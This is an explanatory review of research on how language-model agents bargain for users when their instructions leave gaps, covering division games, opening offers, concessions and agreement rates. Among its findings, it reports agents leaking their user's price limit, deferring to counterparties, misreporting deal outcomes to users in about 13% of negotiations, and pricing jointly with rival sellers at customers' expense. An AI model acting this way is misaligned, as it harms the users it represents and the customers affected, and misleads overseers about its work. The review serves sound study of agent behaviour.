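# How language-model negotiators behave when their instructions leave gaps

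## What a negotiating agent must decide when its instructions are incomplete

A negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains on behalf of a person, called its user or, in economics and law, its principal. Most recent agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The agent reads an instruction, then trades messages and offers with the other party, called the counterparty, which may be a human or a machine. The negotiation ends with or without a deal. Companies already sell such agents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists Pine AI, which negotiates bills by phone and employs Li, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices.

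If a user types only "sell my bike for a good price", the agent must decide what to aim for, since the user may care more about selling this week or staying on good terms with a neighbour than about getting the highest price. When a buyer writes, the agent has to choose an opening price, then how far and how fast to come down. It may have to walk away, but it doesn't know the price below which the user would rather keep the bike. The buyer may ask for the lowest acceptable price or why the owner is selling, and the user hasn't told the agent what is confidential. The user also hasn't said what counts as a good price, and whether $700 is a fine result or a poor one depends on whether the buyer would have paid $750. When the agent reports back after the sale, it must decide whether to mention that it lowered the price by $100 in its second message.

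Instructions are underspecified when they leave open at least one choice that the agent must make. A model's default is what it regularly does with such a choice. A human estate agent or lawyer in the same position can fall back on professional duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of agents that schedule meetings and buy goods for a user, is based on the view that AI agents should ultimately meet similar standards, but for now a language model relies on whatever defaults it acquired in training.

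### Limits, ranges and shares

Each side of a price negotiation has a reservation price, the worst price it would still accept. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines this as a maximum for a buyer and a minimum for a seller. If the seller's minimum is below the buyer's maximum, the prices between them form the bargaining range, also called the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). Any price strictly inside the range leaves both sides better off than no deal. Usually neither side knows the other's reservation price, so neither knows the full range.

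Write s for the seller's minimum, b for the buyer's maximum and p for the agreed price. The surplus is b − s, and a side's surplus share is the fraction of it that the price gives to that side:

seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s)

buyer's share = (b − p) / (b − s)

The two shares add up to 1. Microsoft scores its agents on the same scale and calls the score "outcome optimality". An agent scores 1 if it gets the user's best price in the range and 0 if it gets the counterparty's best price.

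If a seller would accept as little as $1.00 for an item and a buyer would pay up to $2.00, the surplus is $1.00, and an equal split of it sets the price at $1.50. Suppose the seller opens by asking $2.40 and the buyer by bidding $1.20. If they split the difference by settling halfway between these offers, the price is $1.80 and the seller gets 80% of the surplus. The seller's ask was $0.90 above $1.50 and the buyer's bid only $0.30 below it, so the final price is higher than $1.50 by half of the $0.60 difference, or $0.30.

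The halfway price between an ask A and a bid B is (A + B) / 2, so every extra dollar on the ask adds fifty cents to the price. This splits the surplus equally only when A + B = s + b, that is, when the two openings are equally far from the middle of the range. Had the buyer opened at $0.60, the halfway price would have been $1.50. Meeting in the middle therefore favors whichever side opens more extremely, and a counterparty who has noticed the habit can choose an opening that exploits it. The seller's gain is limited, though, because against a bid of $1.20, any ask above $2.80 puts the halfway price above $2.00, and a buyer who respects the limit will refuse.

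Negotiators can also split the difference gradually, through matched concessions. A concession is a move from one's previous offer towards the counterparty's. If the seller comes down by $0.20 each time the buyer goes up by $0.20, they meet after three rounds at $1.80, the same price as if they had split the difference at once. If the seller comes down by $0.30 for every $0.10 from the buyer, they meet at $1.50. Matching the other side's concessions preserves the advantage of the more extreme opening, even though it looks even-handed.

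Results from negotiation games loosely fit this arithmetic. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. More extreme opening offers were associated with higher payouts, with a median within-model correlation of 0.39. However, the agents chose their own openings, so the correlation does not establish how much of the gain the openings caused.

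### Where a default could come from

A language model learns its behavior in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. In assistant training, also called post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of well-followed instructions, people's preferences between alternative answers, and rewards for completed tasks.

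A model could learn a default way of bargaining from pretraining, because people have written so much about bargaining. The text includes classified ads, transcripts of haggling, advice on fairness and phrases like "let's meet in the middle", so a model that continues a sale in the usual way may reproduce the usual compromise. But the text also includes manuals for hard bargainers, so its existence alone does not show whether the default would be to compromise or to push for more.

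One known side effect of assistant training is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them rather than what is accurate. Li and Shi describe it as a tendency to defer to the current speaker and trace it to training on human feedback. During a negotiation the current speaker is the counterparty, not the user, so deferring means giving up the user's position. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that transparency, agreeableness and eagerness for consensus serve an assistant well but lead a delegate to disclose information early and prefer agreement even on bad terms.

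That explanation of how finished models behave is plausible but unconfirmed. Testing it requires comparing the same model before and after assistant training. *Coopshift* (2026) includes such a comparison for simple games in which every player chooses whether to cooperate, and the models cooperated less after assistant training in nearly every configuration. If assistant training made models more accommodating in general, they should have cooperated more. But choosing whether to cooperate is different from haggling over a price, so the finding is stronger evidence against the broad form of the hypothesis than against the claim about negotiation.

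### How much the experimenters tell the agent

Whether an experiment reveals a default depends on its prompt, the text that gives the agent its task. Published prompts vary widely in how much they specify.

| Level of instruction | What the agent receives | What it must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | That it is the buyer or the seller, and which tools it has | Nearly everything |
| Role and private limits | Also a reservation price, and perhaps an asking price or budget | Objective, opening, pace, confidentiality, reporting |
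| Role, limits and an objective | Also a line such as "maximise your profit" | Opening and pace; often confidentiality and reporting |
| Detailed bargaining guidance | Also tactics, priorities or rules of conduct | How the guidance applies to the case at hand |
| A user who can be consulted | A private channel to the user | What to ask and when, and how to describe the state of play |

Prompts that give an agent only a role are rare. Microsoft's "basic" condition consists of role and tool descriptions, but the calendar assistant in the same benchmark also starts with a score for every time slot, which encodes the user's preferences. This is hard to avoid because experimenters have to define a user's preferences to grade how well an agent served that user, and they usually pass those preferences on to the agent.

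The second level leaves the most instructive gap. In the Bike Sale game of Pan and colleagues, the seller's agent learns that the asking price is $800, that anything from $700 to $800 is acceptable and that it must not sell below $650. The buyer's agent has a budget of $720 and can stretch to $750. Each agent also learns that it gets nothing if they fail to agree. Neither agent is told that a better price is preferable. A sale at $700 satisfies the seller's instructions and gives the seller half the surplus, since the bargaining range runs from $650 to $750. Calling that a weak result assumes an objective that the agent never received, even if most sellers would share it.

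*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) similarly gives each agent a persona, a reservation price, and the option of trading on the market at that price if the talks fail. In some variants, an agent also receives the other side's reservation price. The template includes an instruction to write down a bargaining strategy in one to three sentences before composing a message. This instruction may itself nudge a model towards strategic play, although it doesn't specify how hard to bargain.

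Pan and colleagues' Buy-Sell game gives the seller a cost of 40 units of play money and a one-line objective, "Higher sale profit is better". The buyer gets a matching line. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) gives much more detailed instructions. Its buyer must maximise expected utility, which the prompt defines as the reservation price minus the agreed price, or zero if there is no deal. Fixed rules forbid the buyer from accepting a price above its limit or revealing that limit. An agent that leaks its limit there is therefore disobeying an instruction, whereas an agent that leaks it in a game that specifies only roles and limits is using poor judgement on a matter its instructions don't cover.

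Negotiating agents are also given different kinds of objectives. The buyer in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) is told to get as close as possible to a target price. If it takes this instruction literally, a buyer with a $60 target should prefer paying $60 to paying $50. The target is also not a maximum, so the agent must decide how far above $60 it may go before no deal is better.

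When experimenters give agents detailed guidance, their view of bargaining influences the result. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gives agents who trade a car a strategy section that ranks their preferences as critical, important or flexible and includes the rule that any deal above the reservation value is better than none. A high rate of agreement in such an experiment is partly due to that rule, so it isn't evidence that models tend to close deals without being told to. Microsoft's "defensive" prompt pushes the other way by instructing the agent to consult every available source and press for the best outcome for the user.

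An agent can also fill a gap by asking its user. Pan and colleagues run each game with and without a user, who is simulated by another language model. When the user is present, the agent normally starts without the private limits and preferences, and is prompted to ask for guidance before making or accepting proposals. The user can brief the agent at the outset, answer questions during the talks and refuse the final deal. So here too, in most of these games, an agent that asks its user what to do is following its prompt.

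Many experiments that readers might cite for models' default behaviour do state an objective, and some state much more. They can still be informative about defaults, because an agent told to maximise profit has to choose an opening offer and how fast to concede. If it concedes at once, its tendency to concede has persisted despite an instruction that discourages it. A near-equal split is harder to interpret. If the prompt gave only a role, the split could reflect the agent's view of what the user wants. If the prompt said to maximise profit, the agent either failed to follow the objective or calculated that the counterparty would refuse anything less. A finding about defaults is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters report what they told the agent.

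### Five claims to test

Reports of how models fill gaps in their instructions repeatedly describe five tendencies. A model could show one without the others. For example, an agent might offer an equal split and still keep its user's limit secret.

- Models make fair offers. Left to propose a division, they choose something near equal shares where a self-interested player would ask for more. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, cite earlier work by Ross, Kim and Lo, who adapted classic economic games for language models and found stronger altruism than in people.

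- Models concede early. They take large steps under little pressure, or accept the first offer that arrives. In a simulated marketplace that Microsoft ran before its benchmark, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

- Models split the difference, as when two agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) settled on $65 for a bicycle after an ask of $75 and a bid of $55. Other results do not fit. Shah and colleagues set up a house sale with a bargaining range from $225,000 to $235,000, and the human negotiators' median price was $230,000, the exact middle. Two of the four models had a median of $225,000, which hands the buyer everything.

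- Models reveal their user's limit. Shah and colleagues report that several of their seller agents disclosed their reservation prices early, against instructions. Li and Shi separate this from two neighbouring failures. An agent that answers "$12,000" when a buyer asks for the seller's minimum has leaked the limit. An agent that agrees to $11,500 under an ultimatum has capitulated, and one that calls the seller "pretty motivated" has weakened her position without naming any figure.

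- Models flatter the user in their reports, making the deal or their own conduct sound better than it was. Pan and colleagues found misreporting to the user in about 13% of negotiations with a user present. Their category covers any account that conflicts with the record or omits an important alternative, whether the error makes the news better or worse, so the figure measures inaccuracy and leaves the question of flattery open.

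## Fair offers in one-shot division games

Most of the evidence that language models make fair offers comes from division games, short experiments in which one player decides how to share money with another. Economists designed them to measure how far people depart from self-interest. They are easy to give to a language model because a few lines of text state all the rules and the answer is a number or a choice between two options.

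### What selfish players would do, and what people do

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and chooses how much to pass to an anonymous recipient, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would pass nothing, but people pass about 28% on average, according to earlier research cited in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

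In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing or very little. A selfish responder accepts any offer that beats rejection, so a proposer who expects a selfish responder keeps nearly everything. Real responders sometimes punish a low offer by rejecting it, even though they end up with less. A generous offer therefore doesn't show whether the proposer cares about fairness or only fears rejection.

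In the trust game, an investor can give money to a trustee. The money grows when transferred, and the trustee then either returns a share or keeps it all. A selfish trustee keeps it all, so an investor who expects this doesn't invest.

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the second sees the first's choice before choosing. In one version, both get 65 points if they both cooperate and 25 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. The second mover gets more points by defecting whether the first cooperated (90 instead of 65) or defected (25 instead of 10). If the first mover expects the second to be selfish, the first defects too, and both get 25.

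That version is one of 18 games in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026). The paper's human benchmark is an experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger, in which 112 people chose between two options at each decision. Only about half of them proposed an equal split in the ultimatum game, and fewer than a third cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated more often when the expected payoff from cooperating was higher.

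### What the models chose

John Horton ran division games on versions of GPT-3 in 2023. According to Lu and colleagues, GPT-3 reproduced several well-known patterns in human choices, and its choices shifted when the prompt gave it different preferences. Other early results were mixed. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) cites one team that found GPT-3.5 shares the human leaning towards fairness and cooperation, and another that found GPT-4 less forgiving and more rigid.

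*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) revises Horton's study, replacing GPT-3 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek. The games come from a 2002 experiment by Charness and Rabin, in which a dictator picks one of two fixed allocations. For example, the dictator might choose either to keep 600 and give 400 or to keep 300 and give 700. Some pairs require a choice between equality and a larger total. Each model played every game 100 times without further guidance and 100 times under each of three assigned personas, one caring only about fairness, one only about the total payoff and one only about its own payoff.

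Models given a persona nearly always acted as it implied. When they had no persona, their choices differed markedly from people's and from one another's. Llama-3-70B appeared selfish, while the other three tended to pick whichever allocation had the larger total. None of the four favoured equality by default, whereas 52% of people in one game chose 400 each over an unequal allocation with a larger total, which is the kind of choice a fairness norm should produce.

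Zhang and colleagues let the dictator name any share of 100 units and got quite different results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave away 46.4% on average when the prompt described no persona. Calling the decision-maker generous raised this only to 49.1%, and calling it selfish lowered it to 22.1%, not far below what people give. The two Llama models differ in size and version, so the format alone may not explain the contrast. But the format could still matter, because a player who can name any number has the obvious option of 50, which is missing from a choice between two lopsided allocations.

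Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 50 sessions and ran the same games on o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The choices below are averaged over the six sets of payoffs in each game.

| Decision | People | GPT-4o, shortened prompt | GPT-4o, original lab instructions | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate as first mover | 30% | 97% | 95% | 1% | 2% |
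| Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Trust: invest | 44% | 97% | 94% | 0% | 1% |
| Trust: return a share | 33% | 95% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Ultimatum: propose an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Ultimatum: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

Under the shortened prompt, the two reasoning models played almost exactly as a textbook selfish player would. That prompt told every model to maximise its points, so they were also following instructions, whereas GPT-4o was not. GPT-4o almost always accepted splits as uneven as 80–20 but accepted 85–15 splits only 54% of the time, a drop that its average acceptance rate doesn't show. People accepted 85–15 splits 81% of the time.

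To compare GPT-4o with people, Lu and colleagues fitted both sets of choices to a standard formula. Leaving out a small term for moral reasoning, it reads:

utility = own payoff − α × (amount behind the other player) − β × (amount ahead of the other player)

The estimated utility penalty for each point a player is behind, α, was 0.16 for people and 0.04 for GPT-4o. The penalty for each point ahead, β, was 0.24 for people and 0.61 for GPT-4o. A β above 0.5 means that a player who is ahead gains utility by giving points to the other player. Handing over one point shrinks the lead by two, which at a β of 0.61 is worth 1.22 points of utility, more than the point given up. At 0.24 it is worth only 0.48, so the player keeps the point. Lu and colleagues treat these values as a summary of behaviour and make no claim about what the model wants. Their caution is justified, because GPT-4o's choices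 hardly moved when the payoffs changed, and a player who was trading off points against inequality would have responded to them.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and GPT-4o's results differ from those of its reasoning-trained successors, which is a good reason not to apply any of the percentages to newer models. Some ultimatum experiments don't measure default behavior. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors of LLMs in Ultimatum Games* (2025) reports 2,700 games with six models, but the prompts gave each player greedy, fair or selfless beliefs, so an agent with fair beliefs that offers half is following its prompt.

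### How much the wording mattered

In Lu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o cooperated about 95% of the time at all three decision points of the prisoner's dilemma when given the instructions that Van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people. With a shortened prompt, its cooperation rate as second mover after the first mover had defected fell to 2%, while the other two rates stayed the same.

A second mover who cooperates after the partner has defected gives up between 5 and 20 points and rewards the defection, which neither fairness nor reciprocity would justify. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o generally follows a fixed rule of cooperating whenever possible, and this describes its play better than a concern for the players' combined total does. Cooperating after a defection does raise the total, to 100 points from between 30 and 60. But an agent that cared only about the total would also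 exploit a cooperator when that raised it. In one of the six payoff sets it does, because mutual cooperation yields 90 points in all and a defection yields 100, yet GPT-4o cooperated there every time under the original instructions.

The original instructions are long and were evidently written for people in a room. They tell participants to raise a hand if they have questions, refer to figures that the model cannot see, and describe the games with letters in place of payoffs. They explain how choices turn into money but don't tell participants to maximize their earnings. The shortened prompt cuts most of this and adds an objective: "You should make decisions based on what you think will maximize your points." It also changes the currency and the value of a point.

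The added objective can't explain the whole effect, so this isn't simply a default that disappears once the instructions fill the gap. In another test, Lu and colleagues removed the line about maximising points and told GPT-4o instead to act as a "purely self-interested participant" whose goal was to earn as many points as possible. This objective is at least as clear, yet cooperation after a defection rose to 34%. In a third version, which also lacked the line, they told the model to weigh what would happen if everyone acted as it did, and the rate was 0%. Several things changed at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

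The answer format may also have contributed. Lu and colleagues give the model two sample answers for this game, and one of them is to cooperate first, then repay cooperation and punish defection. GPT-4o's play under the shortened prompt matched that sample. The samples can't explain the difference between the prompts if both versions included them, and o3-mini was given the same samples and did not copy them. Still, the match makes it harder to conclude that GPT-4o arrived at a reciprocal strategy by itself.

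GPT-4o, however, behaved much the same whether the prompt valued a point at 50 cents, $50 or $5,000. This is unsurprising, because the model never receives the money. For the same reason, its willingness to give money up can teach us only so much.

### Rival explanations for a fair offer

A model that offers half may be applying a fairness norm. It may also be trying to avoid rejection, repeating what its training text included about famous experiments, or treating the prompt as a request for the socially proper answer.

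Prudence can explain most of GPT-4o's equal offers in the ultimatum game. Lu and colleagues asked each model how often it thought others would accept an unequal split. In their version an equal split gives each side 50 points and a rejection leaves each with 10. GPT-4o expected 72% of responders to accept 60–40, so proposing that split was worth:

0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 10 = 46 points

That is less than the 50 points it could get for certain from an equal split. The same calculation favours the equal split at 65–35 and 85–15. At the three splits in between, the unequal offer is better, but by at most 3 points. A selfish player with GPT-4o's expectations would therefore have lost almost nothing by always offering half. Those expectations were far too pessimistic about acceptance. Van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects accepted 60–40 in 96% of cases and 85–15 in 81%, so against them these offers would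 have earned about 58 and 71 points.

Lu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of a player who maximises its own expected payoff. In the ultimatum game, this model still proposed an equal split every time, and it predicted that responders would accept unequal splits at most half the time. At those odds, an equal split is the most profitable offer. By contrast, o3-mini predicted 95% acceptance and almost never offered half. An equal offer is thus poor evidence of a fairness norm unless the experimenter also knows what acceptance rates the proposer expects.

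Decisions the other player can't respond to are a better test of whether a model is fair only out of prudence. A model that offers half in the ultimatum game only to avoid rejection should offer much less in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. Prudence can't explain Llama-3.1-8B's 46.4% offer in the dictator game, or GPT-4o's behaviour as second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, where the game ends with its choice. GPT-4o repaid cooperation 90% of the time when defecting would have earned it 45 extra points, and 98% of the time when the gain was 5. People did so 15% and 50% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o's prompt told it to maximise its points, yet it gave up points for the other player, and how often it did so depended little on how many.

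Recall from training text is harder to rule out. These games appear in textbooks, lecture notes and thousands of papers, so results on classic games like these may misrepresent how models reason about strategy, as Feng and colleagues warn. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, like people, rejected unfair ultimatum offers more often after the experimenters induced sadness or disgust. Recall is a plausible explanation, since the training data may well include descriptions of this effect, as the paper acknowledges.

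The simplest recall explanation, that models reproduce published results, fails. A model doing this would give 28% as dictator, but Llama-3.1-8B gives far more. Horton and colleagues also point out that their models' unguided choices differ from people's, even though the 2002 paper is almost certainly in the training data. But a model may have absorbed a general idea instead of the data itself. It would offer half if it had learned that fair people split evenly, or keep as much as the rules allow, as o3-mini nearly always does, if it had learned the textbook solution. This looser kind of recall is compatible with nearly any result, so only games that a model cannot recognise will test it.

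One way to build such games is to disguise familiar ones. Lu and colleagues' prompts call the options left, right, north and south and never mention cooperation, though anyone who knows the games could still recognise them from the payoffs. Horton and colleagues went further with a different fairness problem, a survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They had GPT-4 judge the price rise under various political personas, then repeated the test in ten other languages, with ten changed stories (a bakery before a holiday, for instance) and with ten versions written to disrupt the pattern. Left-leaning personas remained stricter than right-leaning ones, although the differences between neighbouring political positions became less clear in translation. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall but weaker evidence against looser recall, because a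 bakery that charges more before a holiday raises the same fairness question as a shop that charges more for shovels after a storm.

A more thorough method is to test a model on many games. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) began with a game in which each player requests a sum of money and earns a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. They varied the range of choices, the bonus and the way the money is allocated to generate 883,320 games, most of which have surely never appeared in print. They then drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. GPT-4o predicted the human choices better with prompts based on a theory of how many steps ahead people reason than without special instructions. In the average game, it assigned 1.54 times as much probability to what people did when given the theory-based prompts.

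Manning and Horton's result shows that the unguided GPT-4o is a mediocre stand-in for people in unfamiliar games. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o is fair, because they wanted to predict people and their games mostly test strategic foresight. The same method would work for division games. If a model still offered half across thousands of games with unfamiliar rules about who may reject, what a gift costs and how the money grows, recall would not be a plausible explanation.

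The remaining possibility is that models treat the prompt as a question about proper conduct. Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour fits this well, since it gave nearly as much with no persona as when the prompt called it generous. GPT-4o's stated beliefs fit it too. It predicted that 53% of others would cooperate as first movers but did so itself 97% of the time, whereas people's guesses about others roughly matched their own behaviour. A model answering as if asked what one ought to do would produce this gap, but so would a sincere altruist with a realistic view of others, and the division games alone don't provide enough evidence to distinguish the two.

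Many users may approve of an agent that shares generously when the task is only to divide money. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) asked people to judge models that played on someone's behalf. Participants found low dictator offers less acceptable from a model than from a person, but they did not object more to a model rejecting an ultimatum offer than to a person rejecting one.

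### From division games to bargaining for a user

A model's choices in one division game are an unreliable guide to its choices in another. Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4% of its money as dictator, with no prospect of return, but only 16.4% as investor in the trust game, where the money would grow and some of it might come back. If the model were generous in general, it should have given more as investor. Zhang and colleagues did find that amplifying one set of the model's internal features made it more generous in every game they tried, so its choices across these games have some shared internal basis, but the amount it gives still depends heavily on the game.

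Division games are a limited guide to how a model will negotiate for a user. In most of them, the model plays for itself with imaginary money, so a generous offer takes nothing from anyone relying on it. Pan and colleagues' study is an exception because its games include an ultimatum game with a user present. When an agent sells a user's bicycle, generosity to the buyer leaves the user with less money. A tendency to split equally may not carry over to negotiations either. In Shah and colleagues' house sale, two of the four models typically left the buyer the whole surplus.

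Lu and colleagues compared games with commerce directly by having pairs of agents set prices as competing sellers over 300 rounds, each instructed to maximise its user's long-run profit. GPT-4o, which had been so cooperative in the division games, charged the most. When the prompt discouraged any unprofitable move, its prices came close to a monopolist's. They stayed somewhat above the competitive level even when the agents were told that undercutting a rival brings more sales. The version trained to maximise its own payoff charged less under both prompts. GPT-4o's tendency to cooperate may well have carried over to pricing, but here it meant cooperating with the rival seller, which benefited both users and cost their customers money. Whether a model's cooperativeness helps its user therefore depends on who the other player is.

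A negotiator may also lack the information it needs to make a fair offer. A dictator knows the whole sum and can halve it, but a seller's agent that doesn't know the buyer's maximum cannot locate the middle of the bargaining range. It has to infer a fair price largely from the offers made so far, which the buyer has a strong incentive to distort.

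## Opening offers, concessions and final prices in simulated bargaining

Experimenters simulate bargaining by giving each of two agents a private price limit and letting them alternate offers until one accepts, one walks away or the turns run out. Often the same model plays both sides, which is called self-play. Self-play shows how a model's offers develop, but it can hide how soft or tough the model is, because two soft negotiators may settle at the same price as two tough ones.

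### Opening offers

If agents split the difference, each extra dollar on the seller's ask adds fifty cents to the price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. In the simplest of the nine simulated markets in their benchmark, AgoraBench, a buyer's agent bargains for a single camera. The seller opened at $550 in some talks and at $520 in others. The extra $30 raised the average price by $12.50 (42 cents per extra dollar) when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the buyer, by $14.80 (49 cents) for Gemini 1.0 Pro and by $5.40 (18 cents) for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two Pro models therefore behaved roughly as if they were splitting the difference.

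Psychologists call this pull of an opening number anchoring and usually treat it as a bias. Here it is partly rational, because a buyer who doesn't know what the camera cost the seller has some reason to take a higher asking price as a sign of a higher cost.

Opening first can protect a buyer from the seller's anchor. When Oh and colleagues let the buyer make the first offer, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $9.50 less than when the seller opened at $520, and Gemini 1.0 Pro paid $20.70 less. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $9.60 more, and its average of $485.60 was its highest in the three conditions. Opening first helps only if the offer is low enough, because an offer that is too generous anchors the price too high for the user.

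Models can open aggressively when told to. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now several generations old, play both a buyer and a seller whom the prompt described as "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". In their sample conversations, a seller who will accept no less than $1,000 opens at $2,000, and a buyer who will pay no more than $1,100 responds with an offer of $1,000 or less.

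Shah and colleagues report that in their simulated house sale, all four models, acting as buyers, anchored at $225,000, exactly the seller's minimum. They interpret this as a failure to judge how much room there was to bargain, but a buyer who doesn't know the seller's minimum can't aim for it. The anchoring seems to be a default behavior, though the prompt may also explain it. The buyer prompts printed in the paper come from a follow-up experiment and set a target price of $225,000 and a maximum of $235,000. If the main experiment used the same target, its buyers were bidding what they had been told to aim for.

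### The shape of a concession

To compare how negotiators move after the opening, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers in every negotiation:

offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(a × x − c)

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so offers that follow the curve start near one end of a range, move fastest in the middle and level off near the other end. The middle of the range is d, and b is half its width. The pace a determines how quickly the offers cross the range, and is negative for a seller who is lowering the price. The timing of the crossing depends on c. Earlier models of automated bargaining relied on a single exponent, so they could describe concessions that sped up throughout or slowed down throughout, but not a negotiator who held firm, gave way and then held firm again.

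Burstiness measures the steepest slope of the curve, |a| × b. Shah and colleagues rescale |a| and b to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations before multiplying them, so a burstiness score has no meaning in dollars and can only be used to compare negotiators within the same sample.

The Concession-Rigidity Index (CRI) measures how much of the negotiation falls outside the period of rapid movement:

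CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

T is the number of turns. The curve bends most sharply 0.66/|a| turns before and after its midpoint, so the fast stretch lasts 1.32/|a| turns, where a is the pace. In a six-turn negotiation with a pace of 1, the fast stretch lasts 1.32 turns and the index is 0.78, so the negotiator makes most of its concession in one burst. With a pace of 0.25, the fast stretch lasts 5.28 turns and the index is 0.12, so the negotiator concedes steadily.

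Shah and colleagues then compared 100 self-play negotiations per model with records of people who had bargained over the same house. These are the median results for negotiations in free text:

| Negotiator | Buyer's burstiness | Seller's burstiness | Buyer's CRI | Seller's CRI | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
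| o4-mini | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.58 | $225,000 |

The models' sellers conceded at about the same top speed as human sellers, and their rigidity was close to the human figure. The buyers differed much more. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer hardly moved and captured the whole surplus while the seller gave way, since the buyer's curve centres on $225,000 and its median deal was also $225,000. Shah and colleagues suggest that this buyer was too compliant because its index was close to zero, but a buyer who concedes steadily and one who concedes almost nothing can both have a low index, and only the price distinguishes them.

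The index has other weaknesses. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues define rigidity as the fraction of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats its last offer. A buyer who never moves would score 1 on that definition, but the index's formula gives no meaningful score, because any pace of concession fits a flat line equally well. The negotiations also lasted only five or six turns on average, which is very little data for fitting a curve with four parameters. The paper's "anchor" is ambiguous too. For people, the buyer's anchor is $230,500 and the seller's is $229,500. These can't be opening offers, because the buyer would have bid more than the seller asked. They make sense as the midpoints of the fitted curves, so the claim that people open near the middle of the bargaining range doesn't follow from them.

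Despite these problems, the finding that sellers in self-play conceded most or all of the surplus still holds. Friendly conversation doesn't explain it, because every model's median price stayed within $500 of its earlier value when Shah and colleagues removed the text and let the agents exchange only numbers.

A large early concession doesn't always cost the user money. In one of Deng and colleagues' sample conversations, the seller drops from $2,000 to $1,500, which it describes as a way "to show willingness to negotiate", then to $1,200 and $1,100. These shrinking steps are the classic pattern of early concession, but the seller still captured the entire surplus because the buyer's maximum was $1,100. The seller had opened so high that its first two concessions still left the price above that maximum.

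Some concessions follow no sensible pattern. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later returned to $480 to close the deal. Once a buyer has shown that it will pay $480, a seller has little reason to believe the lower offers.

### How often agents agree

Agents in these simulations nearly always reach a deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low. In the main self-play experiment, 98.9% of the negotiations ended in agreement, as did all 1,440 negotiations between the strongest models of different companies.

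A high agreement rate is weak evidence that models are too eager to agree. In Liang and Xu's experiment, agents earned nothing if they failed to agree, so any profitable contract was better than none. A better test is whether agents also agree when they shouldn't. Deng and colleagues varied the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum across 100 combinations, with ten conversations for each. The agents traded in about 92% of cases where a mutually profitable price existed and only about 5% of cases where none did. These results came after Deng and colleagues revised the prompt. In earlier versions, agents tended to compromise on their limit and sometimes treated it as a target, so the researchers added repeated reminders that the limit was absolute.

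The agents can also hold out too long. In another of Deng and colleagues' conversations, a seller with a minimum of $1,000 turns down offers of $1,000 and then $1,050. The buyer leaves, and both get nothing.

Liang and Xu's agents settled more slowly than fully rational players would in the same game, taking 2.98 rounds on average instead of 1.25. Each round of delay reduced the deal's value at a rate stated in the prompt, and with that reduction included, the agents lost about a third of the available surplus. Rational players agree almost at once when both sides know that delay reduces the deal's value, so a quick agreement shows that an agent conceded too early only if the terms are worse than it could have obtained by holding out.

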